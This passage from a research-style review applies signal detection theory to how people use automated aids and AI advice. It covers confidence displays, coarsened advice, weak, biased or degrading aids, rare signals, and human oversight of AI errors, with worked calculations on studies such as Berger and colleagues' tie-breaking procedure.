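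This trade-off is much less likely with yes-or-no advice. If an AI were right on 55% of yes-or-no questions with an AUC of 0.99, a person could raise its accuracy to about 95% by reversing its least confident answers, whereas with four colours, a person who knows that the AI is wrong must still choose among the other three. In the standard signal detection model, d′ also determines the AUC of an aid with a neutral criterion. The AUC is about 0.63 for an aid that is right 66% of the time and 0.80 for one that is right 84% of the time, so the more accurate aid also has the more useful confidence. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC across 102 variants of older language models, such as Llama 2, on a reading test.

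### Confidence that brought no gain

In the dot experiments described earlier, a typical message was "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Bartlett and McCarley built the aid so that it was right 99.8% of the time when it displayed 2.14 and 71% of the time when it displayed 0.30. The aid raised d′ by 0.07 less when it displayed the number than when it gave only a verdict, with a plausible range from 0.27 more to 0.41 less. An ideal user with a d′ of 2.2 would have gained about 0.35 from the number, so participants probably did not use it fully, but they may have used it a little.

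Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, then tested whether a clearer format would help. They expressed the strength of the aid's evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, or words with or without a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format and remained close to that of the least efficient strategies. Ideal combination requires a likelihood ratio, so difficulty interpreting an unfamiliar number cannot fully explain the earlier result.

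People may respond to an AI's confidence without making better decisions overall. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with an aid that recommended the right one 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (90% accurate) or "somewhat" confident (60% accurate). These students agreed with the aid more when it was highly confident, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than students who weren't shown its confidence.

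The confidence labels were informative enough to help. By themselves, they separated right from wrong recommendations with a d′ of about 1.1. Someone who could already separate them with a d′ of 1.5 would have reached 1.72 by shifting their criterion ideally in response to the labels. The students may have shifted theirs too little, or checked the aid's reasoning less carefully when the label showed high confidence.

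Zhou found an apparent disadvantage of graded advice in X-ray screening. Eighteen students, six at each level of reliability, each used a simple alarm that showed "Danger" or "Safe" and a graded alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. With the simple alarm, team discrimination rose steadily with the aid's reliability, reaching about 2.8 at 90%. With the graded alarm, team discrimination was highest at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, below the aid's own 2.56.

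The peak at 80% is weak evidence that graded alarms suit moderately reliable aids. The graded alarm's results did not differ significantly between the three reliability levels, and the two alarms did not differ significantly from each other at 70% or 80%. Only the simple alarm's advantage at 90% was clear (p = 0.003).

Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and stress, but they did carry useful information. At 90% reliability, a forbidden item was present in 89% of the bags marked "Danger", 43% of those marked "Warning", 22% of those marked "Possible safe" and 2% of those marked "Safe". An ideal screener with a d′ of 2, which is Zhou's rough estimate for the students working alone, would reach about 3.2 with these four messages and 2.9 with two. Even someone who ignored the gradations and copied the aid would have reached 2.56. The group had only six people, so the drop to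 1.87 needs to be replicated before it is used to design alarms. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes it harder to interpret a finding that people did worse than the aid.

### Deliberately coarser advice

If people misuse detailed advice, removing some of the detail may help. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 149 loan specialists, who each decided whether to approve 50 real past applications, ten in each of five conditions. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI advice, the AI's estimated probability of repayment, or only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

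The 50% cut-off worked best. Decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the full probability and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They were also about 7% faster than with the full probability.

Dreyfuss and Hoong explain this with cases where a person's biases would lead them away from the ideal answer. Suppose half of all applicants repay, a specialist privately thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, and the AI reports 65%. If the AI's estimate already accounts for everything the specialist knows, the right answer is to approve. A specialist who treats the two estimates as independent would combine them into 44% and refuse. Now suppose the AI reports only "above 50%", and 80% of applicants with that message repay. The same faulty reasoning gives 63%, and the specialist approves. The message is harder to overrule because it groups this mildly favourable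 case with strongly favourable ones.

This is useful only when people should overrule the AI less often. In the loan experiment, they would have done better still by always following the AI, because it had all of their information and their judgments added nothing to its estimate.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fact-checking, where people did contribute something beyond the AI's advice. They measured people's accuracy at each probability the AI stated and used the shape of that curve to find the best way to report the probability. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when the AI reports 60%, 75% when it reports 75% and 86% when it reports 90%. Merging equal numbers of 60% and 90% cases into a single 75% message would lower accuracy on those cases from 78% to 75%. The measured curve bent the same way, so reporting the full probability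 was best for any case a person had to decide.

But a simpler design with three messages did about as well. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than it was because they gave too much weight to their own judgment. The best policy therefore let the AI decide those cases and sent people only the uncertain ones. Under this policy, showing people the AI's probability added almost nothing. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

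### Limits on choosing by confidence

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to prove that rules combining two parties' answers and confidence can beat both parties only if the correlation between their errors is below an exact threshold. They put the threshold at 0.8 for two parties who are each right 80% of the time.

The theorem assumes normally distributed evidence with equal variances and the best possible combining rule. The threshold formula is exact only when both parties are close to guessing. At 80% accuracy it gives a threshold of 3.2, and since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the formula rules out nothing. A second formula implies that two parties who guess independently could together be right 75% of the time.

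The impossibility claim also conflicts with the ceiling for continuous evidence. For two parties with equal d′ and a correlation of ρ between their evidence, that ceiling is d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ)), which is higher than either party's d′ whenever ρ is below 1. At a ρ of 0.9, the gain is still positive but under 3%. Guo and colleagues' data fit the milder conclusion that high correlation makes the gain small, not impossible. Across 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, combining by confidence gained 4.2 percentage points when the error correlation was below their threshold and a statistically insignificant 0.3 points when it was above.

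*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* cites a proof that any non-trivial fixed rule for combining a human's and an AI's confidence can sometimes do worse than the worse of the two, even when both are calibrated. Calibration describes each one separately, so it does not show how much evidence they share.

### When more detail is usable

Extra detail is most useful when it would change the person's answer. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots made icing decisions with an aid that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less likely to follow wrong advice, and some rejected all low-confidence advice. This crude strategy worked because that advice was usually wrong. In the vehicle task, even low-confidence advice was right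 60% of the time, so the label alone was never a reason to reject it.

Detail about the AI's confidence can also help more when the AI makes more mistakes. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people reached 73% accuracy when the AI's confidence had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 67% when it was uninformative. The dot aid's confidence had a similar AUC of about 0.90, but the aid was already right 93% of the time, so even perfect use of its confidence would have added only about 1.5 percentage points.

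The value of graded alarms may also depend on what else the person has to do. In two 2014 studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and their colleagues, graded alarms helped participants who also had a second task. People with less time to check each alarm may rely more on its stated likelihood to decide which ones need attention. That would make graded alarms more valuable in a busy control room than in most of the experiments described here, where people could examine each case without interruption.

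## Advice that is weak, lopsided or getting worse

A single reliability figure can hide several faults. An aid may carry little information, or it may make one kind of error much more often than the other. It may be used to detect something so rare that most of its alarms are false, or it may have been good once but become worse. The table gives an example of each fault. Half the cases are signals in every row except the fifth.

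| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Reliability | d′ | c | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Weak aid | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% |
| Many false alarms | 98% | 31% | 84% | 2.56 | −0.78 | 76% |
| Many misses | 69% | 2% | 84% | 2.56 | 0.78 | 97% |
| Good aid, signals in 1% of cases | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 | 8% |
| Good aid after losing 5 points | 85% | 15% | 85% | 2.07 | 0 | 85% |

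An aid's d′ is low if its advice is weak and falls if the advice gets worse, while a bias toward one kind of error changes only its c. Rare signals affect neither measure, because both are calculated from the hit and false alarm rates, which don't depend on how common signals are. People's own d′ and c help to show whether they respond sensibly to each fault.

### Weak and strong aids

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved discrimination. Yet people came close to the best performance possible with the weakest aid and fell far short of what was possible with the better ones.

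The 127 people in *Leaving money on the table*, described earlier, also fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and the hardest task, which substantially reduced their accuracy. The study attributes the loss to people not depending more on the aid when it was better or the task was harder.

A calculation shows why that failure would produce this pattern. Suppose half the cases are signals and the aid has a neutral criterion. Suppose also that people always lower their own criterion by 0.5 after the aid's yes and raise it by 0.5 after its no, whatever the aid and the task.

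| Person's d′ | Aid's reliability | Best shift | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with best shift | Accuracy with a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.27 | 77.3% | 78.1% | 77.6% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 1.16 | 77.3% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 2.12 | 77.3% | 96.1% | 88.3% |
| 0.75 | 85% | 2.31 | 64.6% | 85.1% | 75.5% |

Even perfect use of the weakest aid adds less than one percentage point, so there is little to lose and an experiment could easily miss the gain. With the strongest aid, the same habit loses almost 8 points. With the 85% aid, making the task harder increases the loss from about 3 points to almost 10.

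But the pattern alone does not prove that people fail to adjust. Someone who always makes half the ideal shift adjusts in proportion to the aid's quality, but still loses more with better aids. If the person with a d′ of 1.5 did this, the losses in team d′ would be 0.01, 0.19 and 0.40 with the three aids, compared with 0.04, 0.25 and 1.16 with the constant shift. Team discrimination falls short of the ideal in both cases, so researchers need people's criteria after a yes and after a no at each level of reliability to see how much they adjust.

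People's good performance with the 60% aid is also evidence that they don't blindly follow aids at a fixed rate. Someone with an unaided d′ of 1.5 who copied that aid on half of all cases would be right only 69% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. People therefore seem able to discount an aid that is barely better than chance. They may find this harder when an aid is mediocre, since students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment did worse with the 70% aid than alone.

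Zhou found that the team's advantage over the aid shrank as the aid improved. With the simple alarm, team discrimination was about 70% higher than the aid's at 70% reliability, 41% higher at 80% and 11% higher at 90%. An ideal screener's advantage would also shrink, so this pattern doesn't show that the students used better aids less well. An ideal screener with an unaided d′ of 2, the estimate for the students, would beat the same three aids by about 107%, 44% and 15%. If that estimate is right, the students fell furthest short of the ideal with the weakest aid. Bartlett and McCarley found the reverse, but Zhou had only six people at each reliability level.

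People may recognise a better aid without using it enough. In Short (2026), *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. Trust, dependence and accuracy were all higher when the forecasts were right 90% of the time rather than 70%, but people tended to depend on the better forecasts less than they should have. Short also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which higher reliability increased trust about twice as much as it increased dependence. Measuring trust with a questionnaire could therefore overestimate how much a better aid changes people's decisions.

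### Frequent false alarms and frequent misses

In the contingent criterion model, people should comply less with an aid's "yes" the more false alarms it gives, and rely less on its "no" the more signals it misses, because these errors make those answers less informative.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with extreme aids. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while watching a gauge for system failures, which took some mental arithmetic to recognise. Half of the 80 trials had a failure. One aid sounded on all 40 failures and on 32 of the 40 safe trials. Another never gave a false alarm but sounded on only 8 of the 40 failures. Both were right on 60% of trials and had a d′ of about 1.4. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

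| | Team d′ | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect aid | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Frequent false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Frequent misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students did significantly worse with an aid that often gave false alarms than with one that often missed failures or with no aid. The last two conditions did not differ significantly. Yet both aids should have helped slightly, because the first was always right when it was silent and the second was always right when it gave an alarm. A person with a d′ of 3.03 who trusted either aid in those cases and otherwise judged the gauge as before would have reached 3.14.

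The students' criteria did not differ significantly between the groups, but the published agreement rates are more informative. After an alarm from the aid with frequent false alarms, students reported a failure on 93% of the trials with one and 35% of those without, which gives a d′ of 1.86. A criterion shift alone would have left d′ near 3, so these students either took in less evidence from the gauge or sometimes followed the alarm blindly. Widespread blind following is unlikely, because even when the alarm was true they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.91 without an aid. The constant interruptions may have made the gauge harder to judge, but each group had only eight people.

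Students with this aid also controlled the moving target worse than those with the perfect aid, even before any alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, perhaps because people notice them more easily than misses and lose trust in the aid as a whole. But the alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so watching the gauge beforehand could have been sensible preparation. Dixon and colleagues considered that possibility but noted that the students responded slowly, which would be unexpected if they had been preparing.

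Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made misses and false alarms equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. Trust fell by similar amounts with both unreliable aids. Compliance was higher with the aid that tended to miss collisions, and reliance was higher with the one that tended to give false alarms, as the model predicts. This suggests that false alarms damage trust more than misses in other studies partly because they are more noticeable.

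A single c for all aided trials may not show such differences, because it can stay the same while people trust one message less and the other more.

### Telling users about the aid's bias

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) changed an aid's criterion while keeping its d′ at about 2.0 and its reliability at 83%. Seventy people looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. In one setting, the aid gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half the participants the false alarm rate and left the others to discover it.

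When the aid gave more false alarms, the uninformed group also became more willing to report mines, with c falling from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's c barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. Informing people did not significantly affect their discrimination. The informed group trusted the aid more, but neither group's trust depended significantly on the false alarm rate.

Keeping the same overall criterion was close to ideal. The aid's c differed by 0.49 between the two settings, but an ideal user with a d′ of 2 would have changed their overall c by only about 0.05. When the aid gives many false alarms, such a user would give its yes less weight and its no more weight, and the two adjustments nearly cancel. The informed participants may have done this, but their overall c is not enough to show whether they did.

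The instructions may have weakened the test. In the script as printed, the informed group was told before the block with the higher false alarm rate that the aid might find fewer mines, when it actually found more. A correct explanation of the trade-off might have had a larger effect.

Neither version of the aid helped much. People were right on 81% to 82% of images with the aid and on 84% in their second unaided block, which was about as accurate as the aid itself. Their d′ was significantly lower when the aid had the higher false alarm rate than in that unaided block, but it did not differ significantly between the two versions of the aid. The evidence that more false alarms reduced discrimination is therefore weaker here than in the gauge experiment.

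### When signals are rare

Because half of the sonar images contained mines, even the aid with many false alarms was right on 79% of its alarms. If only 1 image in 100 contained a mine, the same aid would be right on about 4% of its alarms. Experiments in which signals are common can therefore make an aid's alarms look far more informative than they would be in practice.

For example, if the good aid in the first table examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are signals, it catches 90 signals and gives false alarms on 990 of the 9,900 noise cases. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or 8%, are true. Half its alarms would be true if signals made up 10% of cases, but fewer than 1 in 100 would be if they made up 0.1%.

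The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds of a signal after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

This aid's alarms multiply the odds by 9, from 1:99 to 1:11. For half of the alarms to be true, the ratio of hit rate to false alarm rate would have to be 99. Raising the aid's criterion to about 1.29 would achieve this without changing its d′, but the hit rate would fall from 90% to 49%. Keeping the hit rate at 90% would require a d′ of about 3.6.

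People should sometimes act on alarms that are usually false. Without other evidence, an alarm that is right 8% of the time still justifies answering yes if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. For a person with a d′ of 1.5, the best criterion after this alarm is 1.60 if both errors are equally bad, but −1.46 if a miss is 99 times as bad. Someone who dismisses most alarms may therefore be responding correctly to rare signals or making a dangerous mistake. Their c after an alarm measures how strongly they lean towards no, but we can judge whether it is right only if we know how common signals are and how bad each error is.

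There is limited evidence on how people use aids when signals are rare. In Kunar's mammography experiments, only 60 of the 305 boxes in each condition were around a tumour, so most boxes were misleading even though tumours were far more common than in real screening. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* varied how common targets were in one baggage-search experiment and found that people used the aid about equally poorly at each level. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people quickly judge the lengths of bars, with targets common or rare. An automated aid and a line marking the cut-off both improved d′, but neither made people process the bars more efficiently. The results also depended strongly on which display people had used first, so they are a weak basis for choosing a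 design.

### Advice that gets worse

An aid can also become less accurate while people are using it, for instance because the cases have changed since its developers tested it. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, simulated this in four experiments at Paderborn University and online, with 131 participants in total. People sorted coloured shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, alone in one session and with simulated AI advice in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images, then about 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again after that.

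The researchers told all participants that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. They also told some to stay cautious, because errors might be obvious to a person and intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones. This extra instruction did not help. Compared with working alone, d′ rose by 0.85 (plausible range 0.78 to 0.93) in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 (0.82 to 0.95) in the other. Peters and Scharlau say in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but the difference is tiny and the ranges overlap. Only one of the four experiments suggested a benefit.

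Peters and Scharlau also sorted the answers by whether the advice was right. They found that sceptical participants gained 0.13 less d′ from right advice and lost 0.07 less from wrong advice, and interpreted this as more under-reliance and perhaps slightly less over-reliance. As explained earlier, half the difference between the values for right and wrong advice measures the gap between the criteria, and their average measures discrimination. On that reading, the instruction narrowed the gap between people's criteria by about 0.10 and changed their discrimination by only −0.03, so it made them depend slightly less on all the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

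Team d′ fell from 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor, then returned to 2.0. The worse advice could explain this drop even if people judged the images as well as before. Over the whole aided session, d′ was 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong, which implies a d′ of about 1.37 for people's own judgments and a gap of about 1.09 between their criteria. Someone with these values who never changed their behaviour would have a team d′ of about 2.1 with good advice and 1.4 during the poor phase, when the advice was right 60% of the time on average.

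However, someone who noticed the decline and ignored the advice would also have had a d′ of about 1.4 in the poor phase. Team discrimination therefore cannot show whether people adapted, but their criteria after each kind of advice could, because these would move closer together if people stopped using the advice.

Participants reported less trust and more distrust only after the advice had fallen below 75% accuracy. When the advice improved, their performance recovered but their trust did not. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the warnings that chatbots display about possible mistakes, and cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a warning reduced over-reliance. That warning stayed on the screen throughout, which may work better than telling people once at the start.

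### Noticing a small decline

Many real declines would be much smaller than the fall to 45%. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which an aid's reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Sixty people used the aid, which started at 75% or 90% reliability, to check smartphone screens for scratches. After training that showed them how reliable it normally was, they checked its answers on 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

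Tan and colleagues measured how large a loss had to be for a typical participant to have a 50% chance of having reported a decline. After 20 trials, this was 18 points for the aid that started at 75% and 16 points for the one that started at 90%. After 100 trials, it had fallen to 2.5 and 4.6 points, so people seemed to need a larger loss to notice a decline in the better aid.

But this threshold depends on both how well participants can discriminate a decline from no change and their criterion for reporting one. Reporting a decline when nothing has changed is a false alarm, so the fitted curves also give d′ and c for noticing a decline. The table applies to a typical participant after 100 trials.

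| Starting reliability | Reports with no loss | Reports with a 5-point loss | Reports with a 10-point loss | d′ for a 5-point loss | c for a 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% | 1.50 | 0.62 |

People were better at detecting a decline in the more reliable aid, but they reported small losses in it less often because they required more evidence, as Tan and colleagues also suggest. The threshold fell over time partly because people came to require less evidence, so more of them reported a decline even when there was none. For the aid that started at 75%, these false reports rose from 2% after 20 trials to 31% after 100.

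A d′ of 1.50 may also be close to the best anyone could achieve from so few cases. If errors occur at random, a person who knew the original reliability exactly and counted every error over 100 trials would have a d′ of about 1.5 when reliability fell from 90% to 85%, and 1.1 when it fell from 75% to 70%. So paying closer attention could have helped these participants only slightly.

Other tasks may leave more room for improvement. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) describes behaviour that made its 20 participants poor at detecting changes in a robot's reliability. At work, people may also wait weeks to learn whether the aid was right, or never learn. An organisation that records the aid's advice and the outcomes can count errors over many more cases than one person remembers. With 1,000 cases, the d′ for detecting a fall in the aid's accuracy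 from 90% to 85% would be about 4.8.

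## Detecting when the advice is wrong

Someone overseeing an AI has to decide whether a particular output is wrong, whereas someone using an aid has to decide about the case itself. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying signal detection theory to the overseer's task, with wrong outputs as the signal cases and correct outputs as the noise cases. The overseer's d′ then measures how well they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, and their c measures how much evidence of an error they need before they report one.

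This approach, advice-level detection, is the exception noted earlier in which researchers should sort answers by whether the advice was right.

### What counts as an error

Langer and colleagues use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs. To call an output unfair, someone must choose a standard of fairness, and that choice affects how good the overseer appears to be at detecting errors.

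Suppose an overseer checks 100 hiring rounds run by an AI. In 50 of them, the AI selected men at a much higher rate than women. The overseer reports 40 of these rounds as unfair, and 5 of the others. If every large gap counts as unfair, the overseer's d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. But a different standard might allow gaps that reflect the applicants' qualifications. If that leaves only 20 unfair rounds, and the overseer reported 16 of them, the other 29 reports are false alarms. The same 45 reports then give a d′ of 1.19 and a c of −0.24.

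The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. They add that the unbiased right answer may be impossible to identify for many oversight decisions. Without that answer, nobody can calculate an overseer's hit rate or false alarm rate.

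The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output. Awareness could make people overrule more advice without making them better at choosing which to overrule. The cautionary instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiments had roughly this effect.

Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both d′ and c. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. It also includes organisational factors, such as how much time people have and how clearly responsibility is assigned. Training people on an AI's typical mistakes should mainly raise d′. Requiring a written justification for every override would probably make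 people demand more evidence before they object.

### Why discrimination between good and bad advice matters

An early analysis shows what happens when people choose which advice to accept but cannot tell good advice from bad. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper that dates from 1989, consider an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice, regardless of whether it is correct. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The final accuracy is

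0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

This is worse than the aid or the user alone. Accuracy changes linearly with the share of advice the user accepts, so the best policy is either to follow all of the advice or to ignore it and spend the whole time on the problem.

Choosing whether to accept each piece of advice is worthwhile only if the user can tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough. The table gives three of Lehner and colleagues' examples, with d′ calculated from the acceptance rates in each.

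| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Advice-level d′ | Aid's accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 70% | 55% |
| 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 55% | 68% |

In the second row, the user does better with the aid than alone, but would do better still by copying it. With a neutral criterion, this user would need a d′ of about 1.5 to beat the aid. In the last row, the user beats both the aid and their own unaided accuracy, even though the aid is less accurate than the user alone.

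Users can also benefit from knowing when they are likely to fail. If they correctly predict 70% of the time whether they will solve a problem, and use the 70%-accurate aid only when they expect to fail, their accuracy is 74%.

Lehner and colleagues also consider an aid that solves every problem the user can solve. Accuracy is then 67%, compared with 74% on the same assumptions without this overlap. The overlap makes a user who rejects correct advice more likely to have a correct answer of their own, but a user who rejects wrong advice never has one, and this second effect is larger, so accuracy falls by 7 points. Lehner and colleagues conclude that the overlap has only a small effect, but they compare the 67% with a figure from a different example.

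### How people respond to advice that contradicts them

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues measured how well people make this choice. They combined ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks including diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI systems were right in 77% of cases. These systems are now old (one was ChatGPT 3.5), so the results are mainly useful as evidence about people.

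People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in 62% of these. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues say they follow Langer and colleagues' approach but define a hit differently. The table applies both definitions to the same pooled rates.

| | Langer and colleagues | Berger and colleagues |
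|---|---|---|
| Hit | Reporting a wrong output | Accepting correct advice |
| Hit rate | 80% | 34% |
| False alarm | Reporting a correct output | Accepting wrong advice |
| False alarm rate | 66% | 20% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| c | −0.63 | 0.63 |

d′ is the same either way, but the sign of c reverses. A study that reports a "conservative" criterion therefore needs to make clear whether people were reluctant to accept advice or to object to it. The rest of this section uses Berger and colleagues' definition, so a positive c means reluctance to accept advice.

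A d′ of 0.43 is low. Given one correct and one wrong piece of opposing advice, someone with this d′ would identify the correct one only 62% of the time. A c of 0.63 means people needed strong evidence before they gave up their own answer. With a neutral criterion and the same d′, they would have accepted 58% of the correct advice and 42% of the wrong advice.

Because the AI was right in most disagreements, the best criterion would have been even more accepting, at −1.12. People would then have accepted 91% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice, and been right in 63% of disagreements instead of 52%. If they had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have been right in 62%. When people discriminate this poorly, choosing which advice to accept adds almost nothing to their accuracy, as Lehner and colleagues' analysis predicts.

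Resisting 80% of wrong advice is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The ideal user described earlier, with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0, would disagree with the aid in 31% of cases, and the aid would be right in 61% of those, much as in the ten datasets. This user would accept 86% of the correct opposing advice and 54% of the wrong opposing advice.

Those rates give an advice-level d′ of only 1.0, although the user's own d′ is 1.5. When people disagree with the advice, their own evidence favours the other answer, which makes correct advice harder to recognise. So 0.43 should be compared with about 1.0, not with people's d′ for judging cases.

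The pooled d′ is probably also somewhat too low, because it mixes people and tasks with different criteria. In four of the datasets, one group worked with advice and another without, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds. If 60% of the unadvised group and 70% of the advised group gave the AI's answer, they inferred that the advice had persuaded a quarter of the 40% who would have disagreed. But when everyone in the unadvised group agreed with the AI, Berger and colleagues recorded an acceptance rate of zero, although nobody had rejected anything. Unanimous agreement is more likely when the AI is right, so this rule makes people seem more reluctant to accept correct advice than they were.

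### A second person who has not seen the advice

Berger and colleagues use the acceptance rates to predict how accurate people will be with advice. If h is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and H and F are the shares of correct and wrong opposing advice that the person accepts, then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × a × H

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. The formula assumes that the person and the AI err independently and that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

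For a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the pooled acceptance rates give

0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 0.754

The alternative that Berger and colleagues tested is the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In the formula, this second person's accuracy replaces both 1 − F and H. If the second person is also right 70% of the time, the result is

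0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826

This gain of 7 points requires a second person in 38% of cases. The estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes that cases which mislead the AI are no harder for people. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. At these rates, accuracy in the example would be 79.6%.

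Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using answers that people had given without advice. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice (plausible range 3.73 to 5.27). The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points across the datasets and was negligible for beer reviews. The procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so it used more human work than the advice it replaced. The comparison does not show what that extra work could have achieved otherwise.

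They attribute the advised people's lower accuracy both to poor discrimination and to accepting too little advice. The pooled rates suggest that the second cause mattered far more. The tie-breakers' choices correspond to an advice-level d′ of 0.48, barely higher than the advised people's 0.43, but their c was −0.31, compared with 0.63 for the advised people. In the pooled disagreements, these two differences together give the tie-breakers about 3.5 more correct answers per 100 cases, and only about 0.3 of these come from better discrimination. Accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have produced nearly the same gain.

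But the procedure has other advantages. The final answer always has a person's support, and people continue to judge cases without the AI's influence, which may help them keep their skills. An organisation could also reserve its best people for breaking ties. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, pairing a low performer with a high-performing tie-breaker was 17 points more accurate than giving the low performer advice. This figure is probably too high, because Berger and colleagues used the same unaided answers both to identify the high performers and to break ties.

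A second person helps little if people are bad at the task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With these figures, the formula gives the tie-breaking procedure an accuracy of about 69%, because a second person who is nearly guessing rejects about half of the correct advice.

### Better decisions with worse error detection

Either advice-level d′ or team discrimination can rise while the other falls. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, half the cases are signals, and neither the AI nor its user is biased towards yes or no. The table compares two ways of presenting the AI's advice. The acceptance rates cover all advice, including advice people would have agreed with anyway.

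| | Plain advice | Persuasive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 70% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 80% |
| Advice-level d′ | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Advice-level c | 0 | −1.24 |
| Final answers correct | 70% | 80% |
| Team discrimination | 1.05 | 1.68 |

The persuasive presentation improves decisions because people follow a good AI more often, but they are worse at telling its errors from its correct answers. If the AI became right only half the time and people kept accepting the same shares of correct and wrong advice, final accuracy would stay at 70% with the plain presentation but fall to 57.5% with the persuasive one. Team discrimination measured while the AI works well is therefore a poor guide to how well people would protect against its failure.

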